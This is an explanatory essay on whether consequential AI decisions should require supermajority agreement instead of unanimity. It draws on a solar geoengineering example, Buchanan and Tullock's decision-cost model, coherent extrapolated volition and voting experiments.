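# Supermajority thresholds in place of unanimity for consequential AI decisions

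## What would it mean for an AI to need a supermajority's agreement before it acts?

A supermajority rule lets a group act only when well over half its members agree. Legislatures and international bodies use such rules, often with thresholds of two-thirds or three-quarters, for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as changing a constitution. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply a related idea to a hypothetical system capable enough to change life for everyone on Earth. People disagree about many things, so it is unclear whose wishes such a system should follow. One answer is that it should act only where people's values agree.

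Read strictly, requiring an AI to get agreement before it acts is a unanimity rule, under which a proposal passes only if no one whose agreement it needs objects. An AI that followed this rule would impose nothing on anyone who objected, but any one person could block what billions of others wanted. The main way of relaxing the rule is to require a very large majority instead, and to protect some individual rights from being overridden by the vote. How large the majority should be is an old question in economics, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated as a trade-off between the effort of reaching agreement and the harm to people who are outvoted.

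### An AI that offers to cool the planet

Suppose an AI proposes to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere, and could do so without help. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the average surface temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year for offsetting this century's projected warming by imitating such eruptions.

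Nobody can opt out of the cooling, and people differ over how much they want, if any. Weitzman coined the word "gob" for a commodity that is good for some people and bad for others. Because the cooling particles are so cheap, he argued, the country that wants the most cooling could impose its preferred level on all the others. A report from Harvard's Salata Institute, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), describes research that finds such a takeover unlikely. If we assume an AI could run the whole programme alone, we have already assumed Weitzman's premise that a single actor could do it.

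The gains and losses from solar geoengineering would be uneven. In *A multi-model assessment of regional climate disparities caused by solar geoengineering*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2014) used twelve climate models to simulate quadrupled carbon dioxide with the sun dimmed enough to return the average global temperature to its preindustrial level. From those runs, they estimated the effects of other amounts of dimming and how far the sun could be dimmed before one of 22 world regions moved further from its preindustrial climate. On temperature alone, every region in every model benefited from each increase up to 85% of the full dimming. On rainfall alone, any dimming made at least one region worse off in eleven of the twelve models. Nine regions were worse off in at least one model, but none were worse off in all twelve, so nobody could predict with much confidence which regions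 would lose.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves no one worse off and at least one person better off. Whether cooling passes that test depends on what people care about. Kravitz and colleagues gave temperature and rainfall equal weight, after scaling each by its natural year-to-year variation, and found that the test allowed 91% of the full dose in the median model. This was largely because warming shifts temperature far more than rainfall on that scale. A farmer who depends on the monsoon may weigh the two differently. The study is highly idealised, and its regional averages hide people within each region who would be worse off.

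Refusing also does harm, because the planet goes on warming if the proposal fails. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, POST, puts warming at 1.4°C by 2025 and around 2°C by 2050 on current emissions pathways. It adds that cooling might reduce climate risk globally while increasing it in some regions.

### Why unanimity fails among billions

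If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to a proposal, about 8,000 would object. For the proposal to have even odds of passing unanimously, each person's chance of objecting would have to fall to roughly one in 11.5 billion.

Real opposition to planetary cooling is much more common than that. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, reports that the Council of the European Union called in April 2026 for a moratorium on deployment, and that African ministers and a growing number of small Pacific island states favour a permanent agreement not to use the technology. Mary Church campaigns against geoengineering and has reason to stress such news, but under a unanimity rule any one of these governments could block the proposal.

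People object for different reasons. Some would lose rain. An outlier, someone whose sincere values are far from almost everyone else's, might believe that humans should not alter the sky, whatever the benefit. A hold-out would not suffer from the cooling but withholds agreement to extract a concession, such as a large payment. Unanimity gives each of them a veto, and no one can tell from a bare "no" which kind of objector gave it.

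Unanimity is attractive because it protects each person from what the AI does, but it doesn't protect them from what happens when the AI does nothing. If one person vetoed action on climate change, for example, others could lose their crops.

### Thresholds as numbers of people

The supermajority threshold, q, is the share of people, above one half, who must agree before a proposal passes. Even when q is close to 100%, many people may not agree. In a population of 8 billion, for example, a proposal could pass at q = 99% without the agreement of 80 million people.

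| Threshold q | People who must agree | People who may object and still lose |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 billion | up to 2 billion |
| 95% | 7.6 billion | up to 400 million |
| 99% | 7.92 billion | up to 80 million |
| 99.9% | 7.992 billion | up to 8 million |
| 100% | 8 billion | none |

Four hundred million is more than the population of the United States, and 80 million is close to that of Germany. The 75% row comes from Weitzman, whose proposal did not involve AI. He proposed a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, in which three-quarters of the votes could raise the level of cooling and one-quarter could lower it. He chose three-quarters "somewhat arbitrarily", by assuming that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, and acknowledged that the scheme was almost surely naive.

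At a threshold of q, any group larger than 1 − q is a blocking minority, because it can stop a proposal by voting together. If the threshold is 99% of the world's population, no individual can block a proposal, but just over 80 million people can, and several governments each represent more than that. The opposite danger is majority domination, where the winning side imposes serious harm on people it can reliably outvote. Climate losses, for example, tend to cluster geographically. If the objecting 1% all live where the same monsoon is failing, they will lose this vote and probably the next one on the same question. Raising q shrinks the group at risk but doesn't limit what the majority may do to it.

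If an AI needs 95% of humanity to agree before it acts, people who never answer in effect count as refusals, whereas they would have no effect if the AI only had to check whether anyone objects. More than two billion people are children, so a literal 95% is out of reach unless somebody answers for them.

### Decisions by an AI, decisions about AI

Cooling the planet would be a decision that an AI makes about the world. People also make decisions about AI, such as whether to build a system and what to allow it to do. *Aligned to whom?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises world leaders to separate the question of whether to rush ahead with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from the question of what to do with it if somebody could build it safely. It treats the first question as the urgent one.

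*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes forms of authorisation ranging from a yes/no vote before development begins to a set of minimum criteria for the finished system, such as a limit on bias in a program that filters job applications. What happens when the threshold isn't met matters as much as the threshold itself. A 95% requirement will block most new systems if the vote is to authorise them, but will let nearly all of them through if the vote is to forbid them.

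*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers having governments vote on updates to rules that AI chips enforce. An update would need k of n votes, so a state could block one alone only if it had more than n − k votes (at least 21 if the rule is 80 out of 100). If a major state had too few votes to do this, the others could pass rules that slow down the chips it mainly uses, perhaps to force it to share its technology. The paper also gives a reason to leave states open to this, which is that a supermajority able to overrule one state can check a dangerous concentration of power.

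A running AI makes far too many decisions for people to vote on each one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) formalizes one alternative, in which society consents to a set of acceptable options based on the consent of individuals. One of its examples is an automated energy grid whose operators decide which actions the system may take without human approval.

Another shortcut is to replace people's votes with modelled agreement, an AI's prediction of what they would agree to. Current language models already rely on something similar. Developers pay annotators to compare pairs of responses, fit a scoring function to the comparisons and train the model to score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions the scoring function ranks responses as a Borda count would, by how often a randomly drawn annotator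 prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This tends to favour compromise responses that no group of annotators strongly dislikes. But the method has to generalise from a small sample of annotators to everyone else, and it produces a ranking however little people agree, with no threshold of agreement below which the system must refrain from acting.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for modelled agreement is an early one, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is for B even though he chose A. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and should act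 where those wishes cohere.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes are neither "muddled" (self-contradictory) nor "spread" (unpredictable) and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence grows as more people agree and as they care more, and shrinks as more people disagree. He says this is not a simple majority vote, because a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He also proposes that the AI be more cautious about "yes" than about "no".

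A supermajority threshold counts how many people agree, while coherence also takes into account how strongly they feel. Suppose 90% of people would mildly like cooler summers and the other 10% stand to lose their harvests. Weitzman's assembly would approve the cooling, but on Yudkowsky's account the 10% might stop it, which seems the better result. However, an AI would have to compare how strongly different people feel, using its own models of their minds, and Yudkowsky gives no formula for the comparison. People outside the system could not easily check a claim about coherence, whereas anyone can check whether 95% of votes were in favour.

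Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, illustrates the intended scope. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should stay out of pizza toppings, on which no such agreement exists. The article repeats that a small group with strong objections can decide the outcome, which spiteful minorities might exploit.

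The 2004 essay does not make wide agreement a fixed requirement. Yudkowsky came to fear that his rules on coherence might demand "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could improve on the programmers' first design, so he made them optional. He suggested that high confidence in a modelled agreement of 78% to 82% might be enough for the AI to write its own successor, with direct voting to come later. He also refused to write a Bill of Rights into the starting design because he thought this would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and he wrote that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted that, without one, 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

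### The combined rule

The rule to test against these difficulties allows an AI to take a consequential action only if a share q of people, set close to 100%, agrees to it and the action overrides no protected right. A protected right is a person's interest that no vote, however large, may override without that person's consent. In the cooling case, the AI might need 99% agreement, and it would still have to refuse any plan that deprived some people of their drinking water unless those people consented.

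No author appears to have proposed combining a supermajority threshold with protected rights for AI decisions. Weitzman proposes a supermajority vote for a planetary decision, but without an AI or protected rights. Yudkowsky proposes an AI that waits for wide agreement, but he rejected including protected rights. Many national constitutions do combine a demanding amendment procedure with individual rights, though few put those rights entirely beyond amendment.

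Combining a supermajority vote with a list of protected rights creates a difficulty that neither has alone, because each right gives its holder a veto. If the list includes a right to unchanged rainfall, all 8 billion people regain a veto, and the cooling proposal is no easier to approve than under unanimity. If the list leaves out food and water, the 80 million people whom a 99% vote can overrule have little protection.

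## How do Buchanan and Tullock work out the best threshold?

A rule that sets q "close to 100%" doesn't say exactly how high the threshold should be. Weitzman chose 75% for his climate assembly, and someone else might defend 95% or 99.9%. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about democratic constitutions, Buchanan and Tullock offered a general method for deciding how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. They argued that each person would want the threshold that minimizes the sum of the harm she expects from being outvoted and the effort of reaching agreement.

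### Wicksell's rule for taxes

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had seen much the same trade-off in 1896, in an essay that appeared in English in 1958 as *A New Principle of Just Taxation*. He thought it a "blatant injustice" to force people to pay for activities that do not further their interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, describes the procedure Wicksell proposed instead. Anyone proposing new state spending must say which taxes will pay for it. Parliament votes on the spending and the taxes together, and the package passes only if almost everyone approves. Representatives whose voters would pay more than they gain can refuse, so the proposer has to redraw the taxes until nearly everyone gains on balance. Wicksell thought a plan that could not win even half the votes under ordinary taxes might pass quickly once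 its sponsors could change who paid.

Wicksell started from full unanimity but relaxed it because a single voter could block what nearly everyone wanted, and a veto invites blackmail. The encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut* gives his thresholds as three-quarters or seven-eighths, and adds that he recognised the trade-off. He also exempted spending that the state already owed to third parties, since parliament would have to approve it anyway.

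He thought consent was fair only if people started from a fair distribution of wealth, a condition that later users of his idea often drop. Filoso points out that near-unanimity can never bring that distribution about, because the rich would lose from it and would vote no. An AI that needed 99% agreement would have the same difficulty changing any unfair arrangement that benefits more than 1% of people.

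### The harm from losing a vote

In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions," chapter 6 of their book, Buchanan and Tullock consider one person and one kind of activity, such as road repair. Her external cost is the present value of what she expects to lose when other people make decisions against her interest. They plot this cost as a curve against the number of people who must agree, from one to the whole group of N.

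At the far left, any one person can order the group to act. Suppose any resident can have the city repair her street and charge it to all taxpayers. She will ask for repairs whenever the benefit to her exceeds her own small share of the bill. Everyone else will do the same, so the city will spend too much on roads. Fewer such decisions go through if two people have to agree, and fewer still if three do, so the curve slopes downward. It reaches zero only when all N people must agree, because each of them can then stop anything that would harm her.

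Chapter 7, *The Rule of Unanimity*, illustrates why external costs do not reach zero before unanimity. Many owners hold drilling rights to a single pool of oil, and each loses when the others pump too fast. An owner with unusually modern equipment may well support collective limits on drilling, then find that the majority sets quotas that suit the others better than him. He may be better off than with no limits, but he still bears an external cost that he could avoid only with a veto.

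A proposal that harms some people can still win unanimous support if the winners compensate the losers. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours by more than it would cost to clean up, both sides would accept some combination of a tax on the neighbours and a subsidy to the factory. In the cooling example, people who gain from lower temperatures might pay farmers who lose rain. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity. In their view, the only advantage of a lower threshold is that decisions are easier to reach.

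This conclusion depends on where Buchanan and Tullock start. *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism*, an essay in Liberty Fund's Liberty Matters forum, objects that they begin from a world in which nobody may do anything until everyone allows it. The essay contrasts this with the economist Anthony de Jasay's view, which starts with all acts permitted and leaves people to bargain over the harm. The objection is serious for citizens, because Buchanan and Tullock's starting point puts their private lives under collective control, but it has less force for a powerful AI, whose freedom of action the rule isn't meant to protect.

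### The trouble of reaching agreement

Decision cost is the time, effort and bargaining a person expects to put into the group's decisions. Buchanan and Tullock count only the effort of reaching agreement with others, not the effort of making up one's own mind. Decision cost rises as more people must agree, slowly at first and then steeply.

The cost of reaching agreement rises more steeply near unanimity because people become harder to replace. If 60 people out of 100 must agree and one of them demands too much in return, the rest can turn to one of the other 40. When all 100 must agree, each person has a monopoly over consent that the group needs, and she may try to obtain the whole benefit of the agreement for herself. Buchanan and Tullock thought that this cost might approach infinity in large groups, if it includes the value of the bargains that people never strike.

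In chapter 8, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they trace this to the way two people trade. Both would gain at a range of prices, so each hides how much she wants the trade. The effort they put into bargaining only moves the gain from one to the other. Adding a third person makes each slower to concede, because no one is solely responsible if the deal collapses. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003), a paper in *Constitutional Political Economy*, extends this argument to unanimity rules, under which costly bargaining can make a measure fail even if every member favours it in principle.

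Requiring slightly less than unanimity removes much of the difficulty of reaching agreement. Some American towns let a landowner depart from the zoning rules unless 20% of the neighbouring owners protest. A neighbour who refuses a reasonable offer then risks ending up with nothing if too few others join her protest. Buchanan and Tullock used examples like this and everyday experience of committees to support their curve, which rises as more people must agree, but they did not measure it.

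Buchanan and Tullock also expected agreement at any given threshold to be harder to reach in larger groups. A simple majority of 100 citizens needs 51 people to agree, while a simple majority of 1,000 needs 501, although one citizen's expected harm from a bad decision may be about the same in both. So a small community should normally choose a higher threshold than a large one for the same activity. For 8 billion people, this argument favors a lower threshold, unless AI makes agreement among billions much easier.

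### A choice made before anyone knows her side

If people chose a new threshold for every vote, those who expected to win would want a low one and those who expected to lose would want a high one. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this by having people choose one rule for a long series of future decisions. The chooser does not know which issues will come up or whether she will be in the majority on any of them. She assumes she will sometimes win and sometimes lose, so self-interest leads her to pick the rule that is best for a person in a random position. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to players who agree on the rules of a game before playing.

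This device spares Buchanan and Tullock from comparing one person's happiness with another's, because the chooser weighs only her own gains in the votes she wins against her own losses in the votes she loses. It does not settle how people should agree on a threshold if their choices differ. A group that voted on its voting rule would need another rule for that vote, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone has to agree at this first, constitutional stage, and say that they prefer to put the problem aside. But eight billion people will not all agree on a threshold for AI decisions, just as they will not all agree on cooling the planet.

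The chooser's ignorance also has to be real. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has "little relevance" to a society with sharp class, racial or religious divisions, if those divisions produce predictable coalitions and one of them already has the advantage. Its members know they will usually win, so they have no selfish reason to agree to a high threshold. The cooling example only partly meets this condition. The twelve climate models that Kravitz and colleagues compared disagreed about which regions would lose rain, so many people could not tell in advance how the first vote would affect them. Ten years into the programme they would know, and it would be much harder to agree on a rule for deciding whether to continue.

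### Adding the two curves

To find the best rule, Buchanan and Tullock add the two curves together and look for the lowest point of the sum. If that point is at K on the horizontal axis, the chooser wants K of the N members to agree, a threshold of K/N. A higher threshold would add more to her bargaining costs than it took off the harm to her, and a lower one would add more harm than it saved in bargaining.

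They drew their curves without equations, so an illustrative case needs some simple ones. Let external cost be E(1 − q), which falls in a straight line to zero at unanimity. Let decision cost be d/(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 100%. At the bottom end of the scale, where a decision needs almost nobody's agreement, the two costs are E and d. If we write s for 1 − q, the share of people who can object and still lose, the total is

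Es + d/s.

The slope of this total with respect to s is E − d/s². It is zero when s² = d/E, so the total is lowest when

1 − q = √(d/E).

If E is 25 times d, then 1 − q is √(1/25), or 20%, and the best threshold is 80%.

| Threshold q | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5d | 2d | 14.5d |
| 60% | 10d | 2.5d | 12.5d |
| 70% | 7.5d | 3.3d | 10.8d |
| 80% | 5d | 5d | 10d |
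| 90% | 2.5d | 10d | 12.5d |
| 95% | 1.25d | 20d | 21.25d |
| 99% | 0.25d | 100d | 100.25d |

The total changes little between 70% and 90%, so misjudging E or d somewhat makes little difference. In this example, a rule that is too strict is also far worse than one that is too lax. Both results come from equations chosen for their simplicity and not based on data. The only general lesson is that the best threshold rises with the harm people fear and falls with the difficulty of reaching agreement.

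The chooser must also decide whether the group should settle the matter at all. Buchanan and Tullock compare the lowest total cost of any threshold with the cost of leaving the activity in private hands. Suppose that leaving it alone would cost her 12.5d. Any threshold between 60% and 90% is then better than no collective decision, and 80% is the best of them. Below 60% she has too much to fear from the majority, and above 90% the bargaining costs too much. If leaving it alone would cost her only 8d, every threshold would cost her more, so she would prefer no collective decision. For an AI that may act only by agreement, leaving things alone means that the AI does nothing, so the harm of a warming planet counts towards the cost that the best threshold is compared with.

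### Rights and ordinary business

Buchanan and Tullock think it rational to have several thresholds, because the two curves differ from one activity to another. They describe two broad categories of activity.

Decisions that change people's human or property rights are more dangerous because they could take away the chooser's home or livelihood. Her external cost therefore stays high as the threshold rises and drops sharply only near unanimity. Decision costs may hardly matter to her by comparison. Unless she has something close to a veto, she may prefer to live with the problem the decision was meant to solve. Buchanan and Tullock again use the example of zoning, where a board may need the consent of nearly all the owners nearby to change the permitted use of one plot.

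The other category is the ordinary business of government, such as schools, policing, fire safety and mosquito control. People would lose a good deal if everyone acted alone, and no single decision is likely to ruin anyone. The chooser therefore accepts a lower threshold, even though she will sometimes be outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock do not set a number for either category, and they expect that a constitution might contain more than two voting rules.

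Buchanan and Tullock also describe ways to make a lower threshold safer. If the people who use a service pay for it, or if a law has to treat everyone alike, the majority has fewer opportunities to profit at the minority's expense. An AI's proposal could include similar protections. A cooling plan that automatically compensated farmers for lost rain would give those who were outvoted less to fear, and would justify a lower q than the same plan without compensation.

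By this test, an AI that runs an energy grid is mostly doing ordinary business, while an AI that changes the rainfall people's farms depend on is close to changing their rights. In cases like the second, Buchanan and Tullock would raise the threshold for the whole group, which gives a veto, or nearly one, to people with nothing at stake. The combined rule instead protects the right, so only the person who holds it has a veto.

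### When the curves have other shapes

The method gives a single best threshold between the extremes only if the total cost curve is bowl-shaped. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that nothing guarantees this. Buchanan and Tullock's own curve for decisions about rights bulges upward before it drops. The decision-cost curve may bulge upward too, because people are often easier to persuade once many others have agreed. If both do, the total is arch-shaped and lowest at one end, so the best rule is either unanimity or no collective decision at all. With other shapes, several thresholds may tie for best, and people need another criterion to choose among them.

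When some voters share an interest, a modest change in the estimated harm can change the best threshold a lot. Suppose, for example, that slightly more than 5% of people live where cooling would ruin the harvest, and that they would all vote against it. They can block the plan only if the threshold is 95% or higher. The chooser does not know whether she will be one of them, and she puts her expected harm at 20d if they lose and at nothing if they can block. With the decision costs from the table, her total is 22d under a bare majority and 20d under a 95% rule, so she chooses 95%. If she lowers her estimate of the harm to 17d, the total under a bare majority falls to 19d and she chooses that rule instead. Lowering the estimate by 15% has moved the best rule from 95% to 50%, and nobody could make that estimate precisely.

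The most thorough test of the argument is a mathematical model in *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013). They simulated votes among 100 people, of whom 35 tended to lose from the first proposal, 35 tended to gain, and 30 were in the middle. The voters sometimes misjudged their own interests. For a single vote on a single proposal, external cost fell to roughly zero once the threshold passed about 60, because the proposal almost never got that many votes. Raising the threshold further, even to unanimity, gave people almost no extra protection.

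They then let the group try again whenever a proposal failed. Each new proposal was better for everyone, but each round took some of every member's time. When the proposals improved quickly, the best threshold for a typical voter was 95 out of 100. When each improvement was smaller than the last, it was 82. Making each round take ten times as long lowered the best threshold much further. So the best threshold in the model can be near unanimity, provided that rounds are short and each new draft is a real improvement.

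Two further runs show how high thresholds can backfire. In one, each new draft was worse for a group of 50 people and better for the other 50. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 increased the expected harm, because voting continued until it reached a harsher draft that could pass. No supermajority rule operates in that range, but with a losing group of ten instead of 50, the same thing should happen just below 90. In the other run, one group consistently underestimated its gains. Proposals that would have benefited everyone kept failing, especially at thresholds above 85, where a few people's mistakes could block them.

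Parisi and Klick (2002) argue in *The Differential Calculus of Consent* that a stricter rule reduces free riding among coalition members when they strike a compromise, and so increases what people gain from political bargains. With that benefit included, the best rule is closer to unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock thought.

### One person's costs

Buchanan and Tullock's curves show the costs that one person expects, and someone else may expect different costs. By the square-root formula, a person for whom E is 100d would choose 90%, and a person for whom it is 4d would choose 50%. Buchanan and Tullock hoped that people would disagree mostly about how a rule would work, and that discussion could narrow those differences. That is plausible for people who don't know their future interests, but much less plausible for people who do.

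Dougherty and colleagues found that the gap could be small. When improvements shrank with each round, the best threshold was 82 for a typical voter and 88 for a member of the group with the most to lose. When proposals improved quickly, they were 95 and 99. But people in the group that expected to gain bore almost no external cost and were best off with any threshold of 60 or less, so they had the least reason to want a supermajority rule.

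Buchanan and Tullock also argue that when members of a community differ sharply, agreement is harder to reach and people have more to fear from being on the losing side. A near-unanimous rule is then impractical, but members will refuse anything less. Buchanan and Tullock advise such communities to decide fewer things collectively, and to do so in the smallest units that can deal with the problem. Humanity as a whole is about as divided as a population can be. On this reasoning, an AI should leave as much as it can to countries, towns and individuals, and put to a world vote only what can't be divided up, such as the temperature of the planet.

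Even for a single person, it's not obvious that the two costs should simply be added. Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, notes that people take on decision costs voluntarily, while others impose external costs on them. If coercion is bad in itself, a unit of external cost should weigh more than a unit of decision cost, which moves the best threshold closer to unanimity. In the worked example, giving external costs four times the weight would raise the threshold from 80% to 90%. His point has some appeal when an AI would impose the costs, but he offers no way to set the weight.

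### Whether the argument leads above one half

Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about simple majority. They remarked that 51% did not seem much preferable to 49%, and that anyone who favoured one half would have to show that one of the cost curves has a kink there. Dennis Mueller (2003) identified a kink in decision costs, which jump at any threshold of one half or lower because a group can then pass a proposal and later pass its opposite. In a group of 100 with a threshold of 40, for example, 43 members might vote to raise taxes for road repairs and 45 might then vote to cancel the increase. Dougherty and colleagues reply that some institutions avoid the problem. Four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other five have no power to reverse this. Mueller's argument explains why thresholds rarely fall below a majority, but not why a group would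 set one above it.

In *Unanimity and majority rule*, Guttman (1998) questioned the case for thresholds above a simple majority. He argued that we should judge voting rules by the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they don't actually do so. By this criterion, blocking a good proposal is as much a mistake as passing a bad one. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would each gain 1 from a proposal and the other 40 would each lose 1. A person who doesn't know which group she belongs to has a 60% chance of gaining, so she expects to come out 0.2 ahead if the proposal passes. An 80% threshold would block it. When gains and losses are the same size, she does best under simple majority, which is roughly the conclusion of the Rae–Taylor theorem, based on similar premises.

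Buchanan and Tullock reply that the 60 could pay the 40 to win their consent. If the 60 gain more than the 40 lose, some payment would leave everyone better off. Whether that answers Guttman depends on how hard the payments are to arrange. They are easy to imagine among a few landowners but very hard to arrange among billions of people, some of whom object on principle and would refuse any sum.

Simple majority also stops being the best rule once the losers have more at stake than the winners. If each loser loses four times what each winner gains, the person choosing the rule breaks even when 80% of people gain, so she would want a threshold of 80%. Weitzman's three-quarters threshold for cooling comes from the same calculation with a ratio of three to one. A threshold of 99% would need a ratio of 99 to one.

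A more recent paper, *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, reaches a similar result in a model of large committees that vote on one randomly generated proposal after another. Unanimity causes long delays, and a low threshold lets poor proposals through. The best threshold equals the probability that a given member does better than the average member under the proposal. If proposals tend to spread their gains and losses evenly, about half the members do better than average, and simple majority is best. If proposals tend to give most people a small gain and a few people a heavy loss, the best threshold might be 90%. If they tend to greatly enrich a few and slightly harm everyone else, it would be well under one half. The case for a supermajority in this model therefore depends on harm being concentrated on a minority, as it is when a monsoon fails.

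### The 64% rule

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff (1988) gave a different reason for a supermajority, unrelated to the cost of bargaining. Majority voting can produce cycles, in which a majority wants to replace whatever the group chooses. Suppose three equal groups rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Caplin and Nalebuff showed that these cycles cannot occur if a change requires 64% of the votes, under two conditions. Each voter must prefer whichever option is closer to her own ideal, and voters' ideals must cluster around a middle instead of splitting into separate camps. The exact figure is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

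The three groups in the example are separate camps, and their two-thirds majorities would still produce a cycle under a 64% rule. Mueller combined the result with Buchanan and Tullock's model. Dougherty and colleagues report that if cycles add to decision costs at thresholds not far above one half, the total cost is lowest at around 64%. However, Dasgupta and Maskin (1998) show in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* that, among rules that treat all voters and all options alike, simple majority avoids cycles for a wider range of preferences than any other. Supermajority rules favour the status quo, so they don't treat all options alike. When Dasgupta and Maskin replaced equal treatment of options with the requirement that a choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two, unanimity performed best.

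Cycles rarely arise at the thresholds under discussion for AI. In a cycle of m options, a voter with consistent preferences can support at most m − 1 of the m steps. If every step needs a share q of the votes, the cycle must include at least 1/(1 − q) options, which is five at 80% and a hundred at 99%. A group that fears only cycles has little reason to set its threshold far above 64%, so any case for 99% has to rest on the harm that the outvoted would suffer.

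## How costly is it to reach agreement, and can AI lower the cost?

Buchanan and Tullock's decision-cost curve rises steeply near unanimity, but they never measured it. Economists have since paid small groups of students to divide money under different voting rules and counted how often the groups failed to agree. If AI can make agreement easier, the best threshold rises by an amount that depends on why people fail to agree.

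### Three people and £20

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) put 48 Oxford students into groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. Every student proposed a split, all three voted on every proposal, and a computer picked one proposal at random to count. If that proposal had enough votes, the group divided the money that way; otherwise, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, which takes two votes, and half under unanimity. Each played 15 games with changing partners.

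Standard theory predicts that the first proposal in this game always passes, because the proposer offers the others what they could expect to get by waiting. In the laboratory, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference is significant at the 5% level, though Miller and Vanberg warn that their test may overstate its significance. A failed round costs 10% of the money, so first-round failures cost about 3% of the total under unanimity and 1.3% under majority rule. The experimenters chose the 10% figure, so the results show that unanimity causes more delay but not how much delay costs outside the laboratory.

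The two rules also led to different splits. Under unanimity, 99% of proposers asked for between 31% and 40% of the money. Under majority rule, about half the proposals in the first game were equal three-way splits, but the students soon learned that they needed only one other player's vote. In the last ten games, 78% of proposals gave one player nothing, and these proposers kept about 60% and offered their partner about 40%. Players could not lose their own money, so being left out is only a mild version of Buchanan and Tullock's external cost.

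Students also refused more readily when each had a veto. In theory, the lowest offer a player should accept is about 30%. Students rejected 64% of such offers under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a student who refused under majority rule risked being left out next time, which could not happen under unanimity.

Students gained little by refusing an offer. In the 22 cases where a student voted against a proposal that then counted under unanimity, the rejected offer averaged 28% and the next one averaged 32%. Because the delay shrank the total from £20 to £18, the student's share rose only from £5.60 to £5.76, a gain of about 16 pence from a delay that cost the group £2.

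### Groups of seven

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, ran a similar game with 101 students. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50, and half the money disappeared after each failure. This is the share of first-round proposals that passed:

| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
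| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Agreement was harder in larger groups, as Buchanan and Tullock predicted. They also expected unanimity to add more difficulty as groups grew, but the experiment does not support this. The gap between the rules was 14 points in groups of three and 8 points in groups of seven. The effect of unanimity is also less certain than that of group size, because it is only weakly significant once the analysis allows for students in the same session influencing one another.

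Unlike in the first experiment, the students did not become more stubborn when they had a veto. In groups of seven, those voting under unanimity accepted 75% of offers that were above zero but below an equal share, while those voting under majority rule accepted 51%. Proposals still failed more often under unanimity, largely because more people had to say yes. Proposers in larger groups also asked for more, relative to an equal share.

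Even a small chance that each person will refuse can make unanimity unlikely in a large group. In the groups of seven, 91% of the votes on other people's proposals were in favour under unanimity. If one member of a group of 100 made a proposal and the other 99 each independently had a 91% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree about once in 11,000 attempts. If only 80 of the 100 had to agree, almost every attempt would succeed. So agreement can become much easier to reach when the threshold is just below unanimity, even if nobody is bargaining hard.

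Among billions of people, chance refusals average out. A proposal with 91% support would pass nearly every time at a threshold of 90% and fail nearly every time at 92%. If its proposers have overestimated support by two points and the vote fails, repeating it won't help, and they will have to change the proposal or people's minds.

### When a veto costs more, and when it saves money

One reason for delay is that people don't know how badly others need a deal. In a model by Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, a proposer seeks votes from two people, each of whom privately knows what she would get if the talks failed. Someone who would do well without a deal can demand more, so under unanimity everyone has a reason to appear to be in that position, for instance by voting no in the first round. When one vote is enough, a person who votes no may lose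 her place in the deal. In their companion experiment, also published in 2025, agreement was less likely under unanimity, as the model predicts, but the evidence on majority rule was mixed.

Discussion does not remove the difficulty of reaching agreement, at least when talking takes time. In the experiment in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone made a proposal, but groups under unanimity still talked for longer.

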